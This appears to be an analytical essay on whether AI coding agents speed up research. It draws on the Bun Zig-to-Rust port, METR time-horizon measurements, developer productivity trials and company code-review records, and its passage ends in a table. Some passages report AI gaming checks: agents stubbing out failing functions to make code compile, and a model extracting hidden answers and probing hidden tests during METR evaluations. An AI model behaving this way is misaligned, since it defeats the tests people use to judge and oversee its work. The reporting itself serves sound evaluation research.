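# Whether AI can speed up science and engineering by turning weeks of programming into hours of discussion

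## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial intelligence (AI) may speed up science and engineering by taking over the programming that research requires. A researcher would describe the program she needs to a highly capable AI system, discuss the details with it for a few hours, and receive software that would have taken weeks to write. If programming makes up enough of the work of research, whole fields would move faster. A related idea for physical work is that one computer would direct many partly automatic robots to carry out experiments.

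Scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, and Wayne State University had data on the vaginal bacteria of about 1,200 pregnant women and wanted a program that would predict which women would give birth too early. More than 100 groups around the world had already written such programs for a three-month contest. For a new study, the scientists described this task and some related ones to eight AI chatbots and ran the code they returned. Gadye (2026) reports in *AI Bots Accurately Analyze Big Data Set to Predict Preterm Birth* that a master's student and a high-school student had working code within minutes, while experienced programmers would have needed a few hours to a few days. Four of the eight chatbots produced nothing usable.

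In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues at Google (2025) describe a system that repeatedly rewrites a scientific program, scores each version and builds on the promising ones. They argue that writing software by hand is slow and holds up discovery, and report that their system cuts the time needed to explore a set of ideas from weeks or months to hours or days. Qian-Ze Zhu, a doctoral student who worked on the project, says in Harvard SEAS's *AI System Automates Coding for Scientific Research* that methods which might each have taken a week to implement can now run in parallel in a few hours. Aygün and colleagues predict faster progress only in fields where a machine can score the solutions. They also distinguish improving predictive programs from genuine scientific discovery, which requires reasoning about causes and theories.

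### Five premises

The claim joins five premises, and any of them could fail while the others hold:

1. Conversation with an AI system can replace most programming.
2. Programming takes up much of the time that research requires.
3. Machines can do the physical work as well.
4. The steps that remain slow do not cancel the gain.
5. Faster projects produce faster progress in the field as a whole.

Whether conversation can replace programming depends heavily on the specification, a full description of what the program must do, including requirements nobody has stated yet. The preterm-birth study was an easy case because the organisers of the earlier contest had already chosen the data, the outcome to predict and the measure of accuracy. The scientists could put all of this into a single prompt. A researcher starting a new project often has not made these choices and would spend much of the discussion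 making them.

How much of research is programming depends on the kind of research. Dorfman and Brenner (2026), in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, call the repeated testing and refining of computational experiments one of the most time-consuming parts of science. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) lists literature surveys, rebuilding earlier methods for comparison, and data processing as the phases that take the most calendar time. It says AI agents handle all of these well and could cut them from weeks to days. Blekhman, a biologist, points to other delays in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, and breeding a colony of mice with the right genes takes many months. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a project that reuses public data doesn't need to breed mice.

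Such a project also doesn't need robots. When research does need physical work, the claim depends on a controller, meaning a single computer or a group of AI agents acting together that plans the work and sends instructions to many machines. The machines could be fairly simple, as long as each can carry out the step it is given and the controller or a person can help when something goes wrong.

The premise about the remaining steps would matter even if AI did all the programming perfectly. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) assumes that AI beats people at nearly every scientific task that can be done on a computer, and asks what would still limit science. The possible limits are the choice of what to pursue, access to physical equipment, institutional decisions, and validation, or finding out whether a result is true or a product works. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines*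 (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, ranks the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

Even quick and well-checked projects may add little if earlier scientists have already made the easy discoveries. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), on the path from human-level to superhuman AI, raises the concern that more advanced results take more research effort, so a field needs ever more work to keep up the same pace. It also argues that companies could plausibly run hundreds of thousands or even millions of artificial researchers, and that it would be a strong assumption that so many would have a negligible effect.

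### Three measures of speed

"Faster" can refer to three quantities here. The task speed-up is the time a task took before AI, divided by the time it takes with AI. The project speed-up is the same ratio for the calendar time from question to usable result. The rate of progress is how fast a whole field gains useful, correct results.

Suppose a project takes 50 weeks, including five weeks of programming, and an AI system cuts the programming to one working day. The task speed-up is 25, because 25 working days have become one. The whole project now takes 45.2 weeks, so the project speed-up is 50 ÷ 45.2, or about 1.11 (an example of Amdahl's law). A field of 100 such research groups, which used to finish 100 results in 50 weeks, now finishes about 111. If the laboratories that check results can handle only 104 in that time, the field's rate of progress rises by 4%, from 100 reliable results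 to 104.

The preterm-birth study provides real figures for a rough version of this calculation. Sarwal, Tarca and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarking large language models for predictive modeling in biomedical research* that successful chatbots produced code in between a few seconds and two minutes. If an experienced programmer needs four hours, near the lower end of Gadye's range, the task speed-up is at least 120. The whole AI project took six months from start to paper submission. The contest had taken three months, and compiling and publishing its results took nearly two years more. The project speed-up is therefore a little over four. Even this figure is generous to AI, because the contest organisers had to compare entries from many groups, the later study inherited their data and questions, and the AI project was timed only to submission while the contest was timed to publication.

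The gain in knowledge was even smaller. Sarwal and colleagues tested the chatbots on four prediction tasks. The best AI-written program estimated the age of a placenta with a typical error of 1.12 weeks, against 1.24 weeks for the best contest entry. On the other three tasks the best human team scored higher, in two of them by a statistically clear margin. For early preterm birth, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best AI-written program scored 0.59 and the best team scored 0.92. The comparison favored the teams, because they had feedback on their accuracy on the tasks they won and could also use additional data for preterm birth, while each chatbot had a single attempt in the main comparison. AI companies have also released much stronger models since, so a repeat might well narrow the gap.

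Enthusiasts use "progress" to mean far larger changes. Blekhman quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biology into 5 to 10, about ten times the present rate of progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study of a more modest threefold rise. Its organisers asked forecasters how likely it was that AI research itself would soon advance as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20%, and skilled generalist forecasters gave 8%.

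Saving working hours is also different from saving calendar time. Imagine a biologist who sends samples away for sequencing, waits six weeks for the data, and spends three of those weeks writing the program that will analyse them. With AI she finishes the program in an afternoon and saves almost three weeks of work, but she saves no calendar time because the data arrive on the same day as before. Her programming was not on the critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps, which determines the shortest time a project can take. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, includes a similar case in which generating a design faster saves no calendar time if the design was already waiting for a mandatory review. The biologist can still use her free weeks to start a second project. This raises her throughput, the number of projects she finishes in a year, although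 neither project is any shorter.

The difference can also support the claim. A doctor who cannot program may wait two months for a colleague to do three days of work. An AI system that writes the program at once saves three days of labour and two months on the calendar. Adi Tarca, one of the senior scientists on the preterm-birth study, expects such gains, and told Gadye that researchers with little background in data science will not always need to form wide collaborations.

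### I. J. Good's forecasts

The British mathematician Irving John Good put forward most parts of this claim between 1958 and 1965. His *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) is the printed version of a lecture he gave at an IBM laboratory in December 1958. In it he argued that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that "all the problems of science and technology will be handed over to machines". He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years to develop, give or take a factor of one and a half, or about 13 to 30 years.

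Under that forecast, the period in which machines merely help would be short. Good thought a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was near a critical size, so the world would go quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He valued simulating intelligence on ordinary computers partly because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

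Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good wrote that programmers were combining elementary instructions into larger and more intuitive units, and could therefore modify programs "in minutes rather than weeks". He was describing the programming of 1962, not making a prediction about science, though he did infer from it that work on AI would expand exponentially for about eight years. He came closer to the present claim when he asked whether people could program a computer in "ordinary typed language". He thought this would become possible if and only if nearly perfect machine translation did, because translation required a deep analysis of meaning.

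The same essay describes the master computer and its robots. Once machines had surpassed the best human scientists, there would be giant strides every month in medicine and on other pressing problems. The machines would design low-grade robots that took orders from people, but the robots' "brains" would probably be in the main machines, which would communicate continually with the robots' bodies. If the main machines communicated closely enough with one another, whether they were several machines or one would be a matter of definition. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He admitted that machines might reach a limit and be useful only for finding information and for other work that needs an immense memory and little intelligence. Even then, he thought they would almost certainly transform research. The claim about programming requires machines more capable than these, but not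 an intelligence explosion.

A bracketed note at the end of the essay, signed "A. Ed.", raises two objections. Some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a long time to make appreciable progress on them. In some difficult fields, human scientists might also find clues in experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. The editor's example was psychical research, a poor choice because a field can also fail to progress when there is nothing in it to find, but neither objection depends on it. If some problems are intractable, finishing projects faster would do less to speed up progress. The point about untranslatable experience is an early form of the specification problem, since scientists cannot tell a machine what they cannot put into words.

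*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) described a stage that the lecture had nearly left out, in which people and machines would work together. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, and thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. Until then, he thought, the best intellectual work would perhaps come from people and machines in a very close, "symbiotic" relationship. The machine would contribute speed and accuracy in routine calculation, and the person would contribute imagination. Good did not regard that division as fixed, because many ideas that take imagination for a chess amateur are routine for a master. He expected that by about 1980 the achievements of such partnerships would attract large grants for further development.

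An ultraintelligent machine would have to be fluent in ordinary language, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) still expected such a machine within a few decades.

Good's dates have passed, and nobody has yet built a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. But his condition about language now largely holds. Language models can turn ordinary typed sentences into working programs, and they can also translate between languages. *Software Engineering for AI-Driven Science* (2026) describes AI agents that write and run experimental code with limited human intervention.

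## How a conversation with an AI system can replace weeks of programming

People who create software by describing it in ordinary language now usually use a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs, tests and corrects programs over many steps without a person directing each one. With a chatbot, the person has to run the code, copy any error message back and ask for another attempt. A coding agent does these steps itself, working directly on the person's files.

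### From a goal to a working program

The following example and its hours are invented. A microbiologist grows bacteria in plates of 96 small wells, and an instrument measures how cloudy each well is every ten minutes for a day. She wants a program that reads the instrument's files, discards faulty wells, calculates how fast each strain grows and draws the graphs. She programs slowly and would need 120 hours, or three working weeks, to write it.

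With a coding agent, she starts by typing a paragraph about the goal. The agent opens some of her files and asks which wells contain only broth, so that it can subtract their reading from the others. It also asks whether to average repeated wells before or after it fits a growth curve. It then proposes a plan that names the formula it will fit and the files it will produce, and she strikes out a formula that doesn't suit her strains. Correcting the plan at this point takes her one sentence, because no code depends on it yet.

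The agent writes the program and tests for it. The tests are small cases with known answers, such as made-up data for a well whose cloudiness doubles every 30 minutes. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors and changes the code until every test passes. The microbiologist then tries the program on last month's plates and asks for changes. Finally, she checks a dozen results against her own calculations.

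| Step | By hand | Hours | With a coding agent | Her hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the goal | Studies old files, asks colleagues what the program must handle | 12 | Describes the goal, answers questions | 2 |
| Planning | Chooses formulas and code libraries, sketches the structure | 8 | Reads and corrects the agent's plan | 0.5 |
| Writing code | Writes it | 48 | Answers an occasional question | 0.5 |
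| Testing and correcting | Writes tests, traces each fault | 28 | Reads the agent's tests, adds missing cases | 1 |
| Trying it on real data | Finds what is wrong, rewrites parts | 16 | Finds what is wrong, asks for changes | 3 |
| Final check | Compares results with her own calculations | 8 | Does the same, with the agent laying out the figures | 3 |
| Total | | 120 | | 10 |

Her task speed-up is 12. Writing and testing the code takes an hour and a half instead of 76 hours, while the other four steps still take eight and a half hours, down from 44. Even an agent that produced flawless code instantly would save her little more, because she now spends most of her time deciding what she wants and checking whether she got it.

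### Requirements that nobody has stated

The microbiologist asked the agent to discard faulty wells. In the first version, the agent treated any well where nothing grew for several hours as faulty, which was a sensible guess. But the mutant strain she was studying grew very slowly. She had not asked the agent to keep slow wells because it had not occurred to her that anyone would call them faulty, and she discovered the problem when she saw that the strain's line was missing from a graph.

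Once the agent has fixed this, she sees that the results from two older plates look far too high. A colleague remembers that the laboratory replaced the instrument in March and that the old one used a different scale. She could not easily have spotted this second problem before the agent fixed the first. Finding and fixing each problem takes a working version, a careful look and another change, so the discussion takes hours even when the agent writes code in minutes.

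A better agent could shorten the process by reading the laboratory's earlier papers, noticing that the researcher studies slow growth and asking about it at the start. But she can't decide on other requirements until she sees some results, so no agent could learn them beforehand. For example, if one strain grows, stops and then grows again, she has to decide whether to count that as one period of growth or two.

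Professional programmers have unstated requirements too. The SWE-bench benchmark uses automatic tests to check whether AI systems can fix real bugs in public software projects. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short news summary, maintainers of such projects rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. They objected to the code's quality and to breaches of project conventions, which the tests did not cover.

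Stronger models do not necessarily understand requests better. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but finds it extremely hard to work out what the user wants. He had thought models no longer had this weakness. This is one reviewer's judgment, although he reports that most feedback on the model was negative.

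### The port of Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much larger job. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs, and wrote it in a language called Zig. Programmers who use Zig have to release memory by hand, and their mistakes had caused a stream of crashes and memory leaks in Bun. The Rust language rules out many such mistakes automatically. Sumner reports that AI agents translated all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days while he alone supervised them. He is not a neutral witness, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of the company's Claude model.

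Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Other agents worked out and wrote down how long the program needs to keep each piece of data in memory. Sumner read over both documents and then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files.

He ran the full job as about 50 workflows, or repeated loops of work. In a typical loop, one agent made a change, two more looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it. At peak, 64 agents worked at once and wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

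Two minutes into the full run, the agents began to undo one another's work because they shared one copy of the code and used commands that affected all of it. Sumner banned those commands. Later he asked for all the parts of the program to compile, meaning that Rust's compiler could turn them into a runnable program. The agents achieved this partly by putting empty placeholders in place of functions that failed to compile. Sumner had wanted the functions to work as well, but he had not said so. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours.

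According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter for programmers, writing the code took about two days and fixing compiler errors took about 12 hours. Much of the remaining time went into making the program pass Bun's existing tests. After the first full run, 972 test files still failed, and two days later only 23 did. On 14 May, with every test passing on all six types of computer that Bun supports, Sumner made the Rust version the official code.

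The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. By that estimate, the port took about one thirty-third of the calendar time and about one hundredth of the labour. Nobody can check the estimate because, he says, the team would never have spent a year on the port and would have kept fixing the bugs one at a time. If so, the agents made possible a project that would not otherwise have happened, which a ratio of times doesn't measure.

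The job suited AI agents unusually well. The old program was a complete specification, because any question about what the new one should do could be answered from the Zig code. The tests made nearly 1.4 million checks on one version of Linux, and they worked equally well on either version of Bun because they were written in a third language. Sumner had also written the first version of Bun himself, partly by translating someone else's program line by line. He could therefore spend all three hours of discussion on how to translate. The microbiologist has no old program to copy, so she has to spend her hours deciding what the program should do. Besides the discussion, Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output and changing their instructions.

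Sumner lists 19 known cases in which something that used to work broke in the new version. A million checks had evidently not caught these faults, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that checked for errors also added a file to a list that the program needed. Zig runs such lines in every version of a program, but Rust leaves them out of the version that users receive, so the program worked for its developers and failed for some users. In another case, an agent had left in a temporary number that cut the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.

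The Rust version of Bun also fixed 128 bugs. In one test that repeated the same job 2,000 times, the old version used 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one used 609. After 14 May the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and an automatic search for inputs that crash the program. Anthropic began shipping the Rust version inside Claude Code, its coding agent, on 17 June, about six weeks after the port began. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code. When Sumner published his account on 8 July, the public could get the Rust version of Bun only as a preview.

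### METR's time horizons

The Bun port is a single case, chosen by the person who ran it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures more generally how large a programming job an agent can finish. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its metric, the time horizon. An AI system's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon measures how difficult a task the system can do, and when agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people.

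According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For the other tasks, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50% or 80%.

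The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The reason is the shape of the curve, which one can write as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For p to be 80%, (t/h)^k must equal 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/k). If k were 2, the 80% horizon would be half the 50% horizon. The two figures for Opus 4.5 imply a k of about 0.6, which makes the 80% horizon nearly 11 times shorter. A low k means that length is only a rough guide to difficulty for the agent, which fails at some short tasks and succeeds at some long ones.

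METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon, the length of task it completes about half the time, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would therefore help with only some tasks. A researcher whose program has many parts also needs better than even odds on each part. If an agent has an 80% chance of getting each of ten independent parts right, it will get all ten right only about 11% of the time, so testing and review are very important.

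METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it used until the autumn of 2026. To estimate an agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so a few results can change the estimate greatly. Shorter estimates were already imprecise. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours.

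Cheating by the models also distorts the figures. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol had extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer to one evaluation task, and had submitted unfinished work designed to expose the hidden tests for another. The Decoder gives the model's time horizon as 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats the cheating, but METR trusts neither figure.

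On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

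AI agents have a less impressive record in real work than one would expect if a few requests could replace weeks of programming. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses such data to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in actual research. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* (2026) objects that METR's tasks are contrived and that automatic scoring leaves little room for judgment, and concludes that the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

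METR acknowledges much of this. Its tasks come with complete instructions and clear criteria for success, and agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. The human times also come from people new to each project. Someone who already knows the project would often finish faster, so a week on METR's scale may be only a few days for the scientist who wrote the laboratory's code.

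However, Witkin's conclusion is too strong when applied to the claim about programming. A researcher who has talked through her requirements and supplied good tests has made her problem much more like a METR task. The time horizon is then a reasonable guide to how much the agent can do after the discussion, though it doesn't cover the discussion itself. OpenAI's figures include only work that agents finished alone, which is a stricter test than the claim requires. An agent that needs two corrections during a four-hour task would not count, but it may still save the researcher most of an afternoon.

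### When nobody knows the correct output

Bun's old version supplied the right answers for the new one. Scientists often write a program because nobody has the answer yet.

Suppose an astronomer wants to search the brightness records of 100,000 stars for planets. A planet that passes in front of its star makes the star dim slightly at regular intervals. A coding agent writes the search program in an afternoon, and the program lists 12 new candidates. Nobody knows how many planets the records contain, so there is no correct list to check the results against.

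She can still test the program on questions whose answers she knows. She has the agent add 200 artificial dips to the records, and the program finds 180 of them, so it probably misses about a tenth of the planets that cause similar dips. To estimate the false alarms, she flips the records upside down, so that every real dip becomes a bump, and runs the program again. It lists nine dips, none of which can be a planet. If random noise produces about as many false dips in the original records, only about three of the 12 candidates are real, and she doesn't know which.

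Her estimate assumes that noise makes a star look brighter as often as dimmer. But a fault in the telescope might only make stars look dimmer. The upside-down test would then miss the resulting false alarms, and perhaps none of the 12 would be planets. Someone who knows the telescope has to judge whether this is likely.

A coding agent can write each of these checks in minutes, or write the whole program a second time so that the astronomer can compare the results. But two programs from the same model may contain the same misunderstanding, and if she described the dips wrongly, both will search for the wrong thing.

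Choosing the checks is harder to hand over to AI. Newsroom America reports that METR asked AI models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Testing an astronomy program is a different job, but it also requires someone to work out what evidence would reveal a failure. AI companies have improved their models most in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check answers during training, which is harder to do for this kind of judgment. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that work OpenAI's agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

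The astronomer may therefore have her program on the first afternoon and spend the next two weeks testing whether she can trust it. She would have spent the same two weeks testing a program she wrote by hand. If writing it would have taken her three weeks, the whole job shrinks from five weeks to a little over two.

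## What trials and company records show about programming speed

Several groups of researchers have measured how much faster programmers work with AI. Some timed individual tasks, some counted the code they produced, and one group followed the code until it reached users. The measured gain tends to be smaller when the measure is closer to software that people use.

### Time per task

METR ran the best-known experiment between February and June 2025, described by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks that needed doing on their own open-source projects, which they had worked on for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. For each task, the programmer first forecast how long it would take with and without AI, and then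 a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use it. When allowed to use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, which is a task speed-up of 0.84. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists forecasting a cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%. The programmers misjudged the effect of AI even though they could predict fairly well which tasks would take long.

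Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing requests, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. AI slowed them most on the tasks they knew best. They also complained that it lacked the unwritten knowledge of the project that they had built up over years. Becker and colleagues call this evidence about causes speculative, and say AI could still bring large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

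The models in that trial are long out of date, but the programmers' mistake still matters because many claims of large gains rest on self-reports. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial.

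METR began a second trial in August 2025, when more programmers were using coding agents. It covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten people who had also taken part in the first trial, and by 4% for the 47 newcomers. The margins of error are wide, from 38% faster to 9% slower for the first group and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the second. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis by a blogger called TFD, found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

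These figures are probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a trial that would make them do half their tasks without it. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some of their tasks. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A programmer has ten tasks that would each take her two hours by hand. AI saves her five minutes on seven of them and 100 minutes on each of the other three, cutting her total time by 28%. If she keeps those three out of the trial because she would hate to do them by hand, the trial will show a cut of only 4%.

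METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and people who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR concludes that AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its trial "only very weak evidence" of how much. Possible new designs include shorter trials with higher pay and trials in which METR chooses the tasks.

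### The share of code that AI writes

AI companies often publicise the share of their code that AI writes. Google has put this at 75% of its new code, and Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) independently estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States. They trained a program to recognise AI-written functions and ran it on the work of 170,000 programmers.

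These shares don't measure how much faster programmers work. Suppose a programmer spends one day a week writing code and four days on planning, testing and meetings. If AI writes 75% of her code and that saves her three quarters of a day, her week's work takes 4.25 days and she is about 1.18 times as fast. If she then spends three quarters of a day checking the AI's code, she gains nothing, even though AI still wrote 75% of it. In the Bun port, by contrast, AI agents wrote nearly all the code and the gain was apparently very large.

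AI can also produce more code than a task needs. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, although the tasks took longer. People also use AI to build things they would never have written by hand, as the research institute Epoch AI points out in an analysis of engineers who work on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The time these engineers would need to reproduce all their output by hand is therefore only an upper bound on the time they saved.

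Even a count of code per person exaggerates the speed-up. In July 2026, METR (2026) published a method for converting an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic into a gain in researchers' overall productivity. It uses two equations:

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here M is the growth in code output, g is how many times faster coding has become, and U is how many times more productive the researcher is overall. β is the share of her time she spent coding before AI, and σ describes how easily coding can replace her other work.

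Suppose β is 25% and σ is 2. If a researcher produces eight times as much code, she is then coding about 3.6 times as fast and is about 1.7 times as productive overall. The rest of the extra code comes from time she has moved into coding, which now takes up 55% of her week because coding has become faster relative to her other work. If σ is 1, she doesn't move any time and is coding eight times as fast, but she is still only about 1.7 times as productive overall.

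### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, which would be judged by the number of pull requests they merged each month. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program, and merging it makes the changes part of the official code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records the company gave to outside researchers, covering 802 programmers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

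The average active programmer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise may have had causes other than AI, so He and colleagues compared each programmer's output with that programmer's earlier output and with coworkers' output in the same month, including coworkers who never adopted AI. Their main estimate is that by April 2026, AI had multiplied a programmer's output by 1.46. Output rose only about 12% when a programmer first adopted AI, and most of the gain came with heavier use.

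The estimate depends on the method. When He and colleagues compared each programmer only with people who had not yet adopted AI, they found average gains of about 14% and 18% in two versions of the calculation, neither statistically significant. They argue that these versions understate a gain that grows over time. Programmers also chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, and the most productive ones may have used it most.

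The public target doesn't seem to have led people to split their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer working hours explain at most about a fifth of the gain. But He and colleagues acknowledge that none of their checks measures how much the added code accomplishes.

They regard their result as an upper bound for companies in general because conditions at this one were favorable. It was young and keen on AI, and it set no limit on what programmers could spend on AI tools. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per programmer. The company also had many new projects, and adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects that began in 2022 or later but by a statistically unclear 12% in older ones. A company with better models could still exceed this bound.

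### Human review as a bottleneck

At most software companies, a colleague reads a pull request before anyone merges it. The company in He and colleagues' study had 3.1 times as many pull requests in April 2026 as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to read.

The company coped mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. People also reviewed less thoroughly. They left a written comment on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half. After the target took effect, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to go from the first human review to merging.

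The company has seen no clear sign of damage so far. The share of changes that programmers later had to undo stayed about the same, and programmers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the human review had caught little that mattered. But these measures miss bugs that nobody has noticed yet and code that works now but will be hard to change later.

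Records from other companies are less reassuring. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites figures from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, on 22,000 programmers. By May 2026, time spent on review, bugs per programmer and serious faults per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. Faros has a commercial interest in finding such problems, but its data cover 4,000 teams, whereas He and colleagues studied one company.

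Open-source projects often skip review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) report in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, receive no review. AI agents do most of the reviewing that does happen. *On Autopilot?* (2026) describes the same lack of review for pull requests that people and AI write together.

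People working on AI research projects seem to be more careful. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so it may come from a few very active people.

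A scientist who writes programs only for herself doesn't have to wait for reviewers, but no colleague will catch her mistakes either. The microbiologist with the bacterial plates, for example, has to do the final check herself.

### Software released and used

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows code through to release, using data on more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub. It matches each programmer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and compares how the two programmers' output changed.

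The table gives the rise in output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption for three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types, some agents work alongside the programmer, and others work on a task alone. A commit is a saved bundle of related changes, and a release is a finished version for users.

| Measure of output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside | Agents working alone | Total |
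|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
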